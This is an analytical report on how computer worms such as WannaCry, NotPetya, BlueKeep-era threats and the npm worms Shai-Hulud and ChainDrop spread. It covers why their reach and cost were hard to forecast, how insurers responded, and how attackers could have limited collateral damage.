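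They scored each model on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters; lower scores are better. The model with the dormant state had the best score for 14 of the 15 recordings. For one of those 14, it scored −121, while three standard disease models scored −87, −35 and 104. The companion study of the retailer's networks also tested a model equivalent to the formula for random scanning, in which machines never pause or recover. That model had the worst score for all 15 recordings.

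The dormant state improves the description of how an outbreak unfolds but does not change the threshold. An outbreak can still grow only if the infection rate is higher than the recovery rate, because a dormant machine infects others once it becomes active.

In the recorded outbreaks, WannaCry infected only 5 to 10 machines per run, or 14% to 29% of those it contacted. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some of the others may have been immune, but their model assumes that none were. The exploit may also have failed often, as it did in Kryptos Logic's tests. A forecaster who knew exactly how many machines in this laboratory were unpatched, and assumed that the worm would infect them all, would have predicted several times too many infections.

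The researchers estimated the four rates from the finished recordings, and even these estimates are unstable. For one recording, they give an average infection rate of 0.05 and a recovery rate of 0.04, while the companion study gives 0.37 and 0.52. The infection rate divided by the recovery rate is 1.25 in the first case, so the outbreak can grow, and 0.71 in the second, so it should die out. Chernikova and colleagues warn that different combinations of rates can produce almost the same curve, and they prove that the number of infections alone is not enough to determine both the infection rate and N. An office can find N by counting its computers, but nobody can count all the computers on the internet.

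WannaCry searched both local and random addresses, which makes its spread even harder to calculate. Code Red II, an earlier and unrelated worm, also mixed the two, aiming seven-eighths of its probes at nearby addresses. Staniford and colleagues found its spread much harder to model because it depended on how vulnerable machines were clustered.

*Hybrid Epidemics* later modelled such a mixture of local and global spread for Conficker, and its curve closely matches the measured outbreak. But the study took its rates from the outbreak data, and its vulnerable population was the 430,135 machines that Conficker had infected by the end, so the outbreak's final size was an input to the model. The study shows that researchers can reconstruct such an outbreak afterwards, but not that anyone could have forecast its size.

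### Can anyone know the inputs beforehand?

A worm's spread can be calculated very accurately from the right inputs. Bardhan, Montgomery and colleagues (2019) predicted the number of infected machines with an error of less than 4% in *A General Methodology for Deriving Network Propagation Models of Computer Worms*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. But they tested their model on simulated worms, so they knew the size of the network, the share of vulnerable machines and the probe rate exactly. They left network topology for another paper.

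Whoever has a copy of a worm can measure its probe rate in a laboratory, but the vulnerable population is much harder to measure. Several companies regularly scan the internet for machines that accept file-sharing connections, and WannaCry is a good test of how useful such scans are for forecasting. Rapid7 (2017), a security company, reported on the day of the outbreak that its scans had detected more than 1.8 million devices. Its *National Exposure Index 2017* (2017) gave several narrower and broader counts. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, published its results a month after the outbreak in *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*.

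| What the scan counted in 2017 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses that responded on the file-sharing port | 5.5 million | Rapid7 |
| File-sharing services | 2.3 million | Shodan |
| Devices detected by regular file-sharing scans | More than 1.8 million | Rapid7 |
| Machines confirmed to offer Microsoft file sharing | More than 1 million | Rapid7 |
| Those confirmed to run Windows | 800,000 | Rapid7 |
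| Services with the flaw that EternalBlue exploits | 91,081 | Shodan |

Only the last row counts machines that lacked the patch, and that count followed a month of urgent patching. The number on 12 May must have been higher, but the scans do not show by how much. Starting from 10 machines, the hypothetical worm with 10 probes per second would infect about 100 machines in three hours if N were 91,081, but practically all of the vulnerable machines if N were 800,000.

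The counts also depend on who is scanning. Two years after WannaCry, Rapid7 (2019) put the number of exposed Windows file-sharing machines at between 500,000 and 1 million. Scanners that honor requests not to be scanned find fewer machines than those that ignore such requests or hide who they are. An attacker would have no reason to honor them, so an attacker might have a better estimate than a defender.

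News reports sometimes confused exposed machines with vulnerable ones. According to *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019), TechCrunch reported in May 2019 that as many as 1.7 million machines were still vulnerable and that Shodan's figure was about a million. Shodan had found only 91,081 in 2017. The number of unpatched machines is unlikely to have grown more than tenfold, so the later figure probably included exposed machines that already had the patch. Kopriva, a security consultant, discusses a more recent count of about 5,000 systems that still appeared to have the flaw, some of which may be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

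#### Machines that scans cannot see

A scan from outside finds only machines that respond directly to the internet. The TechCrunch report noted that millions more may be behind them on internal networks. Kryptos Logic's lower estimate is that the worm broke into two million machines after the kill switch, more than 20 times Shodan's count of vulnerable services. Both numbers are uncertain, but one would expect such a gap because the worm needed only one exposed machine to get into an office.

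An internet scan would have been almost useless for predicting NotPetya's spread, because none of the machines it infected at Maersk needed to be visible from outside. A forecaster would have needed internal records from Maersk and every other company that used M.E.Doc.

Network owners can scan for machines with the flaw, and some did so in 2017 with a free tool called EternalBlues. According to Threatpost, 11% of the machines the tool checked in its first 12 days were vulnerable. If that share were typical and the unpatched machines were scattered at random, an office with 20 computers would have a 90% chance of having at least one vulnerable machine. The share may not have been typical, since people worried about their networks had more reason to use the tool.

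Erez, the researcher who developed the tool, had expected 7% or 8%, which was fairly good for a specialist's guess. But in the example with 300,000 vulnerable machines, the same error would have lowered N to about 205,000 and the predicted number of infections after three hours from 17,800 to 1,700.

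## How have forecasts of worm damage turned out?

Several warnings correctly described how malware could spread, but they did not reliably predict whether it would spread or how much it would cost. In 2019 Microsoft and the NSA warned that a Windows flaw called BlueKeep could lead to another WannaCry, but no worm followed. In 2016 a researcher described a worm that could spread through npm, a repository of shared software, and one appeared nine years later. No cyberattack has caused losses close to the trillions of dollars in some insurance scenarios, but the record is too short to rule out such losses.

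### BlueKeep

On 14 May 2019, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop Services, the part of Windows that lets people control a computer remotely. An attacker could use the flaw to take over a machine without a password or any action by its user. Microsoft compared the danger to WannaCry and immediately released a patch for Windows XP as well. In 2017, it had released one for XP only after the WannaCry outbreak began.

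Two weeks later, Robert Graham of Errata Security scanned the internet and found 932,671 machines that still had the flaw, The Register (2019) reported. Graham thought few of them were researchers' decoys, according to PortSwigger's *Exploits (may) be coming*. Forecasters had no such count of unpatched machines before WannaCry.

Graham also predicted that a worm would probably infect all of these machines and that the result would be "as damaging as WannaCry and notPetya from 2017 — potentially worse", as quoted by CyberCureME. The NSA issued its own advisory in June. According to Decipher, the agency was worried about another ransomware worm or one that could launch large denial-of-service attacks, which flood websites with traffic.

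The scan did not cover machines inside company networks. PortSwigger considered these far less at risk, but Microsoft warned that a worm could reach them through an exposed machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *1 Million Systems Affected by Remote Desktop Vulnerability (Update)* (2019). Microsoft was probably right, since WannaCry had entered many organisations this way.

The first known large-scale attacks came in late October. Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who had named BlueKeep, was running decoy machines to attract attackers, and the machines began to crash. Marcus Hutchins, who had registered WannaCry's kill-switch domain, examined the crash data and found that someone was using BlueKeep to install a program that generates cryptocurrency. The attackers did not use a worm. They seem to have worked through a list of exposed machines, and their exploit often crashed a machine instead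 of taking it over.

Nobody knows why a worm never followed. Patching explains only part of it, because the security company BitSight still counted about 805,000 vulnerable machines on the internet in early July. The exploit was hard to make reliable, and a worm that crashes most of its targets spreads slowly. The warnings may also have helped to prevent a worm by persuading large companies to patch their internal networks, which no scan could measure.

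Graham was wrong to expect a worm, but nobody can check his estimate of the damage it would have done. The most important unknown in 2019 was the chance that someone with the necessary skill would decide to attack all the vulnerable machines, and a scan that counts those machines cannot measure it.

### The npm worm that a researcher described in 2016

JavaScript programmers usually download ready-made pieces of code, called packages, from npm. Most packages use other packages, known as dependencies, which npm downloads automatically. A package can run a script on the programmer's computer as it installs.

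On 1 January 2016, the researcher Sam Saccone realised that a worm could spread through npm. If a developer installed an infected package while logged in to npm, the worm could add itself to every package that developer maintained and publish them as minor updates. Other developers would then install the updates, and the worm would spread to their packages. Every step used a normal feature of npm, so the worm would not need a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited.

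Saccone told npm on 4 January. Four days later, npm replied that the feature worked as intended and that it did not plan to change it. In March, the CERT Coordination Center's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) warned that such a worm could spread across most of the packages on npm. The center, which is based at Carnegie Mellon University and publishes warnings about software flaws, knew of no practical solution.

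npm acknowledged the danger on its blog and advised developers to switch off installation scripts for packages they did not trust. It refused to disable the scripts for everyone, because many packages depended on them. Instead, it planned to rely on a kill switch of its own. It could stop all publishing while still letting people download packages, then restore the last clean version of each infected one. This was a sensible way to limit an outbreak, but it could only work after someone had noticed the worm.

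The CERT Coordination Center gave the problem a severity score of 6 out of 10, or 3.8 after adjustments that included the share of systems at risk. Under the same version of the scoring system, the flaw behind EternalBlue scored 9.3 and BlueKeep scored 10. The scores mostly reflect how easily an attacker can break into one machine and how much control that gives, not how far a worm could then spread. BlueKeep scored highest of the three but is the only one that did not lead to a major worm.

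#### Which accounts mattered most

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of npm an attacker could reach from a few accounts. It mapped the dependencies among 676,539 packages as of April 2018. It defined a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or through other packages. A maintainer's reach is the number of packages that depend on anything that maintainer can publish.

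The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between about 135,000 and 166,000 others. Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers. Each of 391 maintainer accounts reached more than 10,000 packages, and 20 well-chosen accounts together reached more than half of npm.

An attacker had already hijacked one maintainer's account in 2018 to publish a malicious version of a popular package. Hundreds of other packages had greater reach, so Zimmermann and colleagues thought it likely that "similar, or perhaps even worse, attacks" would succeed. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) pointed to the same danger, noting that npm did not require two-factor authentication and that maintainers with many packages may not have time to keep them all secure.

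These researchers had identified the route, the kind of account an attacker would want and the weakness in its protection, but none of them predicted a date.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The worm, which its makers named Shai-Hulud, arrived in September 2025. It searched developers' computers for the passwords and access tokens they used to publish software, then used these to copy itself into their other packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported that it had infected more than 500 packages.

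A second version followed in November. It infected 796 packages, according to figures from the security company Datadog cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If this version could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it destroyed the files in the user's home folder. There is no evidence on how often that happened.

| Date | Worm | Reported reach |
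|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shai-Hulud | More than 500 packages |
| November 2025 | Shai-Hulud 2.0 | 796 packages, with over 20 million downloads a week |
| June 2026 | Miasma | 73 Microsoft code repositories taken offline |
| August 2026 | ChainDrop | More than 400 packages, with about 2 billion downloads a month |
| September 2026 | A known Shai-Hulud payload | Four package releases |

Miasma used login details stolen earlier and planted malware aimed at AI coding tools, according to *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026). Woollacott (2026) describes the small September outbreak in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. By October, such worms were common enough that the technology writer Rod Trent called them "routine" in the title of *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026).

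ChainDrop was the largest of them. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 4 August 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage package with about 127 million downloads a week. That evening, *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reported that the worm had infected 444 packages in less than four hours. Some infected packages carried valid certificates of origin because the attackers had published them through the maintainers' own release systems.

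The worm spread much as Saccone had described. Microsoft found that the worm used each stolen publishing token to infect every package the token's owner could update. Katie Paxton-Fear, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Muncaster that the method was nothing new after Shai-Hulud.

The forecast of how far such a worm would spread was much less accurate. The CERT Coordination Center had warned that it could infect most of npm. The security company Aikido reported the highest count for ChainDrop, at least 868 infected packages, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. Even if npm had not grown since 2018, that would be about 0.1% of its packages. This does not prove the warning wrong, because it concerned what was possible, but as an estimate it would have been far too high.

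Zimmermann and colleagues' figures are harder to check because they count the packages that depend on a maintainer's code. Many more packages depend on keyv than ChainDrop infected, but a dependent package runs the malicious code only if someone installs the new version before npm removes it. Many projects specify the exact versions they use, which protects them from a bad update until someone changes the settings.

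#### How many people did ChainDrop affect?

The 2 billion downloads a month are the normal traffic of the infected packages, not downloads of the worm. Four hours of that traffic would be about 11 million downloads. That figure is also a poor estimate of the number of victims, because automated systems download the same packages repeatedly, and many would have asked for an older, clean version. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw ChainDrop running in only ten separate environments. The team can observe only some computers, so the true number is presumably much higher, but nobody has published one.

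The number of infected packages is also a poor measure of an outbreak's importance. Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected 796 packages, which together had about 20 million downloads a week, or about 25,000 each. According to Likhith, ChainDrop infected 444 packages with more than 450 million weekly downloads, or about a million each.

Estimates of the financial loss are even rarer. One of the few comes from Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency. Attackers stole about $8.5 million from its users after publishing a malicious version of its browser extension. Trust Wallet said that Shai-Hulud 2.0 had probably exposed the login details they used (Paganini, 2026, *Trust Wallet confirms second Shai-Hulud supply-chain attack, $8.5M in crypto stolen*).

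### Scenarios of much larger losses

Researchers and insurers have also estimated how much a very bad cyberattack could cost. Their scenarios assume that the attack succeeds, so they are not predictions that it will happen.

| Scenario | Assumed attack | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004) | A destructive worm spreads through Windows file sharing in the United States | $50 billion or more |
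| *Business Blackout* (2015) | Malware damages generators and cuts power in the northeastern United States | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |
| *Bashe Attack* (2019) | Ransomware spreads by email and encrypts 30 million devices in a day | $85 billion to $193 billion |
| Lloyd's systemic risk scenario (2023) | An attack disrupts a major financial payments system | $3.5 trillion over five years |

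*A Worst-Case Worm*, by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, came closest to describing NotPetya. The paper imagined a government with a secret exploit for Windows file sharing and a worm that wiped disks and damaged some machines' hardware. It estimated the damage by multiplying the number of infected machines by the cost per machine, counting only direct losses from repairs, lost working time, lost data and replacement parts.

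NotPetya came thirteen years later and cost much less than Weaver and Paxson had estimated. In 2025 prices, the usual estimate of its worldwide losses is $13 billion, while their figure for the United States alone is about $85 billion. One reason for the difference is that they assumed a worm that would exploit a flaw nobody had patched and spread across the whole internet. Patches for the flaws NotPetya exploited had been available for fifteen weeks, and it searched only internal networks.

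The Bashe scenario came from a research project in Singapore whose partners included Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In it, an employee opens an infected email, and the malware forwards itself to everyone in the employee's contacts. Within a day it encrypts 30 million devices, 100 times as many as WannaCry did. The worst version would cost about $6,400 per device. That is a plausible average for companies, so the estimate depends mainly on whether ransomware could spread that far before email providers blocked it.

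For the $3.5 trillion scenario, Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge instead estimated how much economic output the world would lose over five years, compared with a forecast of normal growth. Their figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, which ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Most of the estimated loss would be downstream.

No event on record has come close to the Lloyd's figure. The 24 major cyber events since 1998 that Johansmeyer counts cost $356 billion in total, about a tenth as much. Nothing close to the power-cut scenario has happened either. In December 2015, a few months after Lloyd's published the scenario, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours.

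### What the absence of a catastrophe can show

Johansmeyer finds the Lloyd's scenarios hard to believe because they extrapolate from so little data. In an earlier essay, he argued that the "big one" had probably already happened. He pointed out that two governments released destructive worms within seven weeks of each other in 2017, and that together the worms cost only about 20% as much as Hurricane Ida did in 2021. He proposed using 2017 as a benchmark for a realistic disaster.

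The quiet record is real evidence, but it can exclude only frequent catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a trillion-dollar cyberattack is the same every year. The table gives the chance that none would have occurred in the 28 years from 1998 to 2025:

| Chance of a catastrophe each year | Chance of none in 28 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% |
| 1 in 30 | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 75% |
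| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |

An annual risk of 1 in 5 is therefore almost impossible to reconcile with 28 years without a catastrophe, and a risk of 1 in 10 is unlikely. But those 28 years would be unsurprising if the risk were 1 in 30, which is still large for an event that could cost trillions of dollars. The record is too short to tell a risk of 1 in 30 from one of 1 in 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that the risk has stayed constant, which is doubtful. Far more of the economy depends on computers than in 1998, and more companies share the same few cloud providers. But Windows now has better defences and installs updates automatically on most home computers. Nobody has a good way to weigh these changes against each other.

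Luck also limited some past losses. WannaCry could have cost far more if Hutchins had registered the kill-switch domain a few days later, but loss records include only the actual cost.

Johansmeyer's criticism of the scenarios is therefore fair, but it applies to his own benchmark too. There have been so few events that the largest so far is weak evidence of how large one could be. 2017 is a reasonable example of a bad year, but treating it as an upper limit would be a mistake.

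### Loss per machine

A simpler way to forecast the cost of a worm is to multiply the number of machines it infects by the average loss per machine. Past events give very different averages:

| Event | Estimated loss | Machines affected | Loss per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | $4 billion | 300,000 | $13,000 |
| NotPetya, using Microsoft's count | $10 billion | 20,000 | $500,000 |
| NotPetya, if that count is ten times too low | $10 billion | 200,000 | $50,000 |
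| CrowdStrike update | $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion | 8.5 million | $200 to $640 |

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was an accident, caused by a faulty update to security software that CrowdStrike makes for large organisations. The update made Windows computers crash and then fail to restart. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate, 28 times as many as WannaCry. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

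The average loss was low because the update did not destroy anything. Staff could usually repair a computer by deleting one file, although someone often had to do this at the machine itself. The range is also rough. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the $5.4 billion loss for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, while the 8.5 million machines belonged to organisations all over the world. Dividing the loss by the number of machines gives too low an average, because it leaves out what other organisations lost.

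Averages also don't show how much losses varied between victims. Delta Air Lines said the outage cost it about $500 million and that it reset 40,000 servers by hand. That is $12,500 per server, about 20 times the highest average for the whole event.

Three of NotPetya's victims published enough information for a similar calculation. Mondelez's numbers of machines come from its lawsuit against its insurer.

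| Company | Reported loss | Machines lost | Loss per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | $300 million | 62,000 | $4,800 |
| Mondelez | $180 million to $188 million | 25,700 | $7,000 to $7,300 |
| Merck | $670 million to $870 million | 40,000 | $17,000 to $22,000 |

None of these is close to $500,000, which is further evidence that Microsoft's count was much too low. Together the three companies lost about $10,000 per machine. If that were typical, a total loss of $10 billion would imply about a million infected machines, far more than anyone has counted. The $10 billion figure could therefore be too high, or much of it could be downstream losses.

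#### Why a machine count gives no useful limit

If a forecaster in 2019 had known that a BlueKeep worm would infect all 932,671 machines in Graham's scan, WannaCry's average damage per machine would have given a forecast of $12 billion. NotPetya's average would have given $47 billion or $466 billion, depending on which count of infected machines the forecaster used. The lowest CrowdStrike average, which became available five years later, would give less than $200 million.

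More accurate averages would not solve this, because the loss depends on what each machine does and how long it is out of action. Losing a meeting-room laptop may cost its owner a few hundred dollars, while losing a server that controls where cranes put containers can stop a port. Losing every domain controller at once, as Maersk nearly did, also costs far more than losing them one at a time.

An upper limit would have to use the highest plausible loss per machine instead of the average. For a server that runs a port or a payments system, that loss could be hundreds of millions of dollars. Multiplying it by a million machines gives a number larger than the world economy, which is a valid limit but too high to be useful to an insurer.

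WannaCry disrupted 46 English health trusts that the NHS did not count as infected. A formula that multiplies the number of infected machines by a cost per machine would put the loss at these trusts at zero.

### How insurers responded

#### The Merck and Mondelez lawsuits

Merck and Mondelez claimed their NotPetya losses under property insurance, the kind of policy that covers fires and storms. Their policies also covered damage to data and software. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and several governments had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya.

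Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, in Illinois in 2018 for more than $100 million. They settled during the trial in October 2022 and did not disclose the terms.

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, considerably more than the losses it had reported to investors by the end of 2017. A New Jersey judge ruled in its favour in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion applied only to military action, not to an attack on an accounting-software company that spread to a drug maker, even if a government was responsible. The insurers appealed to the state's supreme court but settled in January 2024, shortly before the hearing.

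The rulings concern old wording written without malware in mind. Insurers had already begun to write exclusions that specifically mention cyberattacks, and the rulings do not establish how a court would treat those.

#### Lloyd's rules for state-backed attacks

In August 2022, Lloyd's told the insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. It worried that malicious code could spread widely enough to cause losses greater than the market could pay.

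The rule requires policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. It does not ban cover for other state-backed hacking. Policies must also state whether they cover computers outside the affected country, and how the insurer and customer will decide which government was responsible.

NotPetya shows how hard this could be to apply. It disrupted Ukrainian banks, airports and government offices, so an insurer could argue that it seriously impaired the country. Whether Maersk's computers in Copenhagen were covered would then depend on the exact wording. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, has published model clauses, one of which keeps cover for "bystanding" computers outside the impaired country. Under that clause, Maersk might have had cover for its headquarters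 but not for the server in Odessa where its infection began.

Attributing an attack to a government can also take too long. Britain and the United States took more than seven months to blame Russia for NotPetya, and a company with thousands of disabled computers needs its insurance payout sooner. Some of the model clauses let an insurer rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible before any government makes an accusation, but that inference could easily lead to another lawsuit.

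#### Limits written into the policy

Insurers now cover most of this risk under separate cyber policies, and many property policies exclude it. Insurers estimate how many of their customers one attack could affect, often with computer models built on scenarios like Bashe. Since 2023, some have sold cyber catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if an extreme event occurs.

The most reliable protection is a simpler one, the maximum payment in each policy. An insurer that has sold 10,000 policies with a limit of $5 million each cannot owe more than $50 billion in claims, however much damage the worm causes. Some insurers set a lower limit per policy for events that hit many customers at once. If that limit were $1 million, the insurer would owe at most $10 billion.

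An insurer can calculate this limit from its contracts before any attack, without knowing about patch levels or network topology. But the limit applies only to what the insurer pays. In the worst version of the Bashe scenario, insurers would cover $27 billion and the victims would bear the other $166 billion.

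## Could the attackers have limited the damage?

Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has a unique official number, and the backdoor in M.E.Doc sent these numbers to the attackers before they released NotPetya. ESET concluded that the attackers could identify exactly which organisation was using each copy of the program. They could therefore have chosen victims individually, but once NotPetya was inside a network, it spread to any machine it could enter, whoever owned it.

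If a computer handled several companies' accounts, the backdoor collected all of their numbers. It could also report on a computer's settings, copy its files and run programs on it, although the May version had fewer features than the June one. The attackers had ten weeks between the first backdoored update and the release. They could have used that time to find out which customers were branches of foreign companies, and perhaps how far some of their networks extended, but nobody outside the team knows whether they tried.

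It is also unclear whether the attackers used the numbers to choose who received the worm. Most Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc, but the police confirmed only a little over 2,000 affected companies. Probably many businesses had not installed the latest update and many victims never contacted the police, but the attackers may instead have spared some customers. They wiped the machine that sent out NotPetya, which probably destroyed any record of a selection.

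### Carelessness, indifference or punishment

The attackers may have wanted to hurt Ukraine and misjudged how far the worm would spread. It used its exploits only against internal addresses. ESET traced the infections abroad to virtual private networks, encrypted links that connected M.E.Doc's users to business partners in other countries. A programmer who assumed that an internal network stayed inside Ukraine could have overlooked these links. Such a mistake would also explain the infections at Rosneft and Gazprom, which the Russian military had no obvious reason to harm. However, the attackers had studied M.E.Doc well enough to hide a backdoor in it, so they probably knew that foreign companies used it too.

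The attackers may instead have expected the worm to spread abroad and not cared. They released it the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, and Craig Williams of Cisco Talos called it "more of a political statement than just a piece of ransomware", according to Fortune (2017). By releasing it, they gave up access to 80% of Ukrainian businesses, as well as to multinationals that used M.E.Doc, according to Talos, quoted in iTnews' *Petya attackers expected to return via new vector*. Talos thought they would not have done so unless they had similar access elsewhere or could easily get it, SC Media reported. This is good evidence that the release was deliberate, but weak evidence of what the attackers thought would happen in other countries.

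The missing precautions are better evidence of indifference. NotPetya checked which antivirus program a machine had and changed its behaviour accordingly. Its makers could just as easily have had it check for Ukrainian language settings and spare machines without them. They evidently added no such check, since the worm disabled tens of thousands of machines at Merck and Maersk outside Ukraine.

Steinberg and colleagues infer mostly from the attack's effects that Russia also meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. A week after the outbreak, the blog emptywheel (2017) summarised Talos's advice as telling businesses to treat anything that touched Ukraine as contaminated. A government that wanted to isolate Ukraine would have welcomed that advice. But M.E.Doc was the quickest way into most Ukrainian businesses, so the attackers had reason to choose it even if they had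 no interest in foreign companies.

Ukrainian police also raised the possibility that the attack was a distraction. According to Fortune (2017), they were examining computers that had stayed online in infected networks, in case the attackers had left something on them. The survival of these computers is weak evidence of a distraction, because NotPetya often failed to enter a machine or to destroy everything on it.

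The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the attackers were indifferent to foreign damage. This explains why they left out an easy check, without assuming they misunderstood how companies connect their offices. They may still have welcomed some of the foreign damage without having planned it.

### How malware makers limit their programs

Limits on malware are almost as old as malware itself. Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013), in *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation*, surveyed 18 programs released between 1982 and 2012. Many of them checked whether a machine was already infected, so as not to infect it twice. Raymond and colleagues distinguish passive controls, where the program examines its surroundings and follows built-in rules, from active controls, where a person sends it instructions. The examples in this table come from their survey:

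| Limit | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check the target's identity | Stuxnet (2010) sabotaged only industrial equipment with a particular configuration | Requires detailed knowledge of the target |
| Check language or location | The first version of Conficker (2008) skipped computers with a Ukrainian keyboard setting or internet address | Settings are only a rough guide to where a computer is or who owns it |
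| No self-copying | The IXESHE campaign (2009) used emails aimed at particular people | The recipient may become suspicious or ignore the email |
| Limit on copies | Melissa (1999) emailed itself to only 50 of a victim's contacts | Each new victim can infect 50 more |
| Expiry date | Welchia (2003) shut itself down on 1 January 2004 | Does nothing before that date |
| Remote stop | The controllers of Flame (2012) could send a command that erased it | Someone has to notice the problem, and the machine has to receive the command |

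These limits can also fail because of mistakes. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, checked whether a machine was already infected. Its author made it ignore the answer one time in seven so it would be harder to remove. The worm copied itself faster than he expected and slowed down much of the network.

Stuxnet, which most analysts think the United States and Israel built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, had limits on its spread that did not work. It should have deleted itself from a USB stick after three infections and from a computer after 21 days, but it did neither and spread to several countries. It did little harm there because a separate check let the destructive part run only where it found specific equipment, such as a controller connected to at least 33 devices that regulate the speed of motors. Owners elsewhere had to pay to remove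 Stuxnet, but it did not break their machines.

A precise check can reveal the attacker's target. Raymond and colleagues point out that if Iran had analysed Stuxnet earlier, it might have guessed that its centrifuges were the target and protected them. The makers of Gauss, a spying program found in 2012, avoided this problem by encrypting part of it with a key derived from settings on the target's computer, so researchers without that computer could not read that part.

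### Which limits would have worked for NotPetya?

An expiry date or a remote stop would probably have come too late for Merck, as NotPetya's one-hour time limit did.

A check for Ukrainian settings would have limited the damage much more. It could have prevented most of the damage at Merck and Maersk while reducing the damage inside Ukraine relatively little, although the worm would have spared Ukrainian computers set to Russian or English. The check would not have protected foreign customers of the Ukrainian companies that the worm disabled.

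The attackers could have limited NotPetya's spread most by removing its ability to copy itself and using the M.E.Doc backdoor to wipe only the computers that ran M.E.Doc. Maersk might then have lost one server instead of tens of thousands of machines. But a Ukrainian bank might also have lost only its accounting computer, and the attackers would have given up most of the disruption they apparently wanted, because that also depended on the worm copying itself.

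### Can attackers aim a cyber weapon?

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, three American specialists in computer security and policy, argue that cyber weapons "as a class are not inherently indiscriminate". They set two conditions for a weapon that can discriminate, which Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, quotes from a draft of their 2017 article:

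- The attacker can direct the weapon at explicitly chosen targets.
- The weapon's effects on those targets cause as little harm as possible to systems that the attacker did not choose.

They give four examples of attacks that caused no damage beyond their original targets: the floods of internet traffic against Estonia and Georgia, Stuxnet, and the attack on Sony Pictures. They also say aiming a weapon takes considerable technical skill and much information about the target.

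The attackers could have used the M.E.Doc backdoor to limit the attack to chosen companies, because it gave them each company's identification number. But NotPetya itself did not select targets, since each copy attacked every machine it could find on the internal network.

Dave Aitel, a security specialist, agrees that software can make much finer distinctions than a bomb. But he points out that an attacker may define a target clearly without knowing what it includes. For example, an attacker who targets the visitors to a certain website cannot know beforehand how many there will be or where they are. Aitel also thinks internet addresses are a poor way to define a target, because several people can share one address and it can belong to someone else the next day.

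Bellovin and his colleagues suggested that countries could mark protected computers, such as those in hospitals, with a special file that malware would look for. Aitel replied that checking for the file would hurt the attacker's secrecy, presumably because defenders could watch for programs that looked for it. Attackers who want to stay hidden would therefore have a reason to skip the check.

The condition about harm to others is harder to meet, because an attacker can hit exactly the right computer without knowing who else depends on it. Acton, in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, distinguishes precision from accuracy. In 1999, American bombs hit the building in Belgrade that planners had chosen, but it was the Chinese embassy, not the Yugoslav government office they meant to destroy. Acton's example from computing is a 2008 US operation against a terrorist website in Saudi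 Arabia. It reportedly disrupted more than 300 other servers because the attackers did not understand the system well enough. Even good information soon becomes outdated as owners update and replace their equipment.

Acton expects attackers to face milder consequences for such mistakes than for a misdirected bomb, partly because they can more plausibly deny responsibility. That weakens their incentive to avoid the mistakes. But he thinks other countries might instead hold states that use cyber weapons to a higher standard, because the weapons can be so precise.

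A more pessimistic white paper from ESET argues from experience with malicious code that nobody can accurately predict the effects of releasing it, and that those who release it can easily lose control of it. This is a good warning about self-copying programs, but Stuxnet shows that losing control of one does not always lead to serious damage elsewhere.

Limits built into a weapon also do not restrict anyone who reuses its parts. WannaCry used the NSA's EternalBlue exploit, which had become public through a leak, so any care the NSA had taken in choosing its own targets did not protect WannaCry's victims. Ten months earlier, in July 2016, Aitel had dismissed the fear that others would repurpose cyber weapons, saying that history showed it was "not a real risk". WannaCry does not directly refute him, because he was writing about weapons that victims capture and study.

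### Two attacks at the start of the 2022 invasion

#### HermeticWizard

On 23 February 2022, a few hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers began wiping computers there with a program called HermeticWiper. In one network they spread it with a worm, which ESET (2022) named HermeticWizard. The worm tried to contact only machines with local addresses. ESET found the wiper on hundreds of machines in at least five Ukrainian organisations and had no indication that the attackers had targeted other countries.

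HermeticWizard was far more contained than NotPetya, but its limit to local addresses cannot fully explain the difference, because NotPetya also searched only internal networks. The attackers who used HermeticWizard did not need a worm to find their victims, because they had broken into the affected organisations well in advance and, in at least one, had probably taken over a server that managed the whole network.

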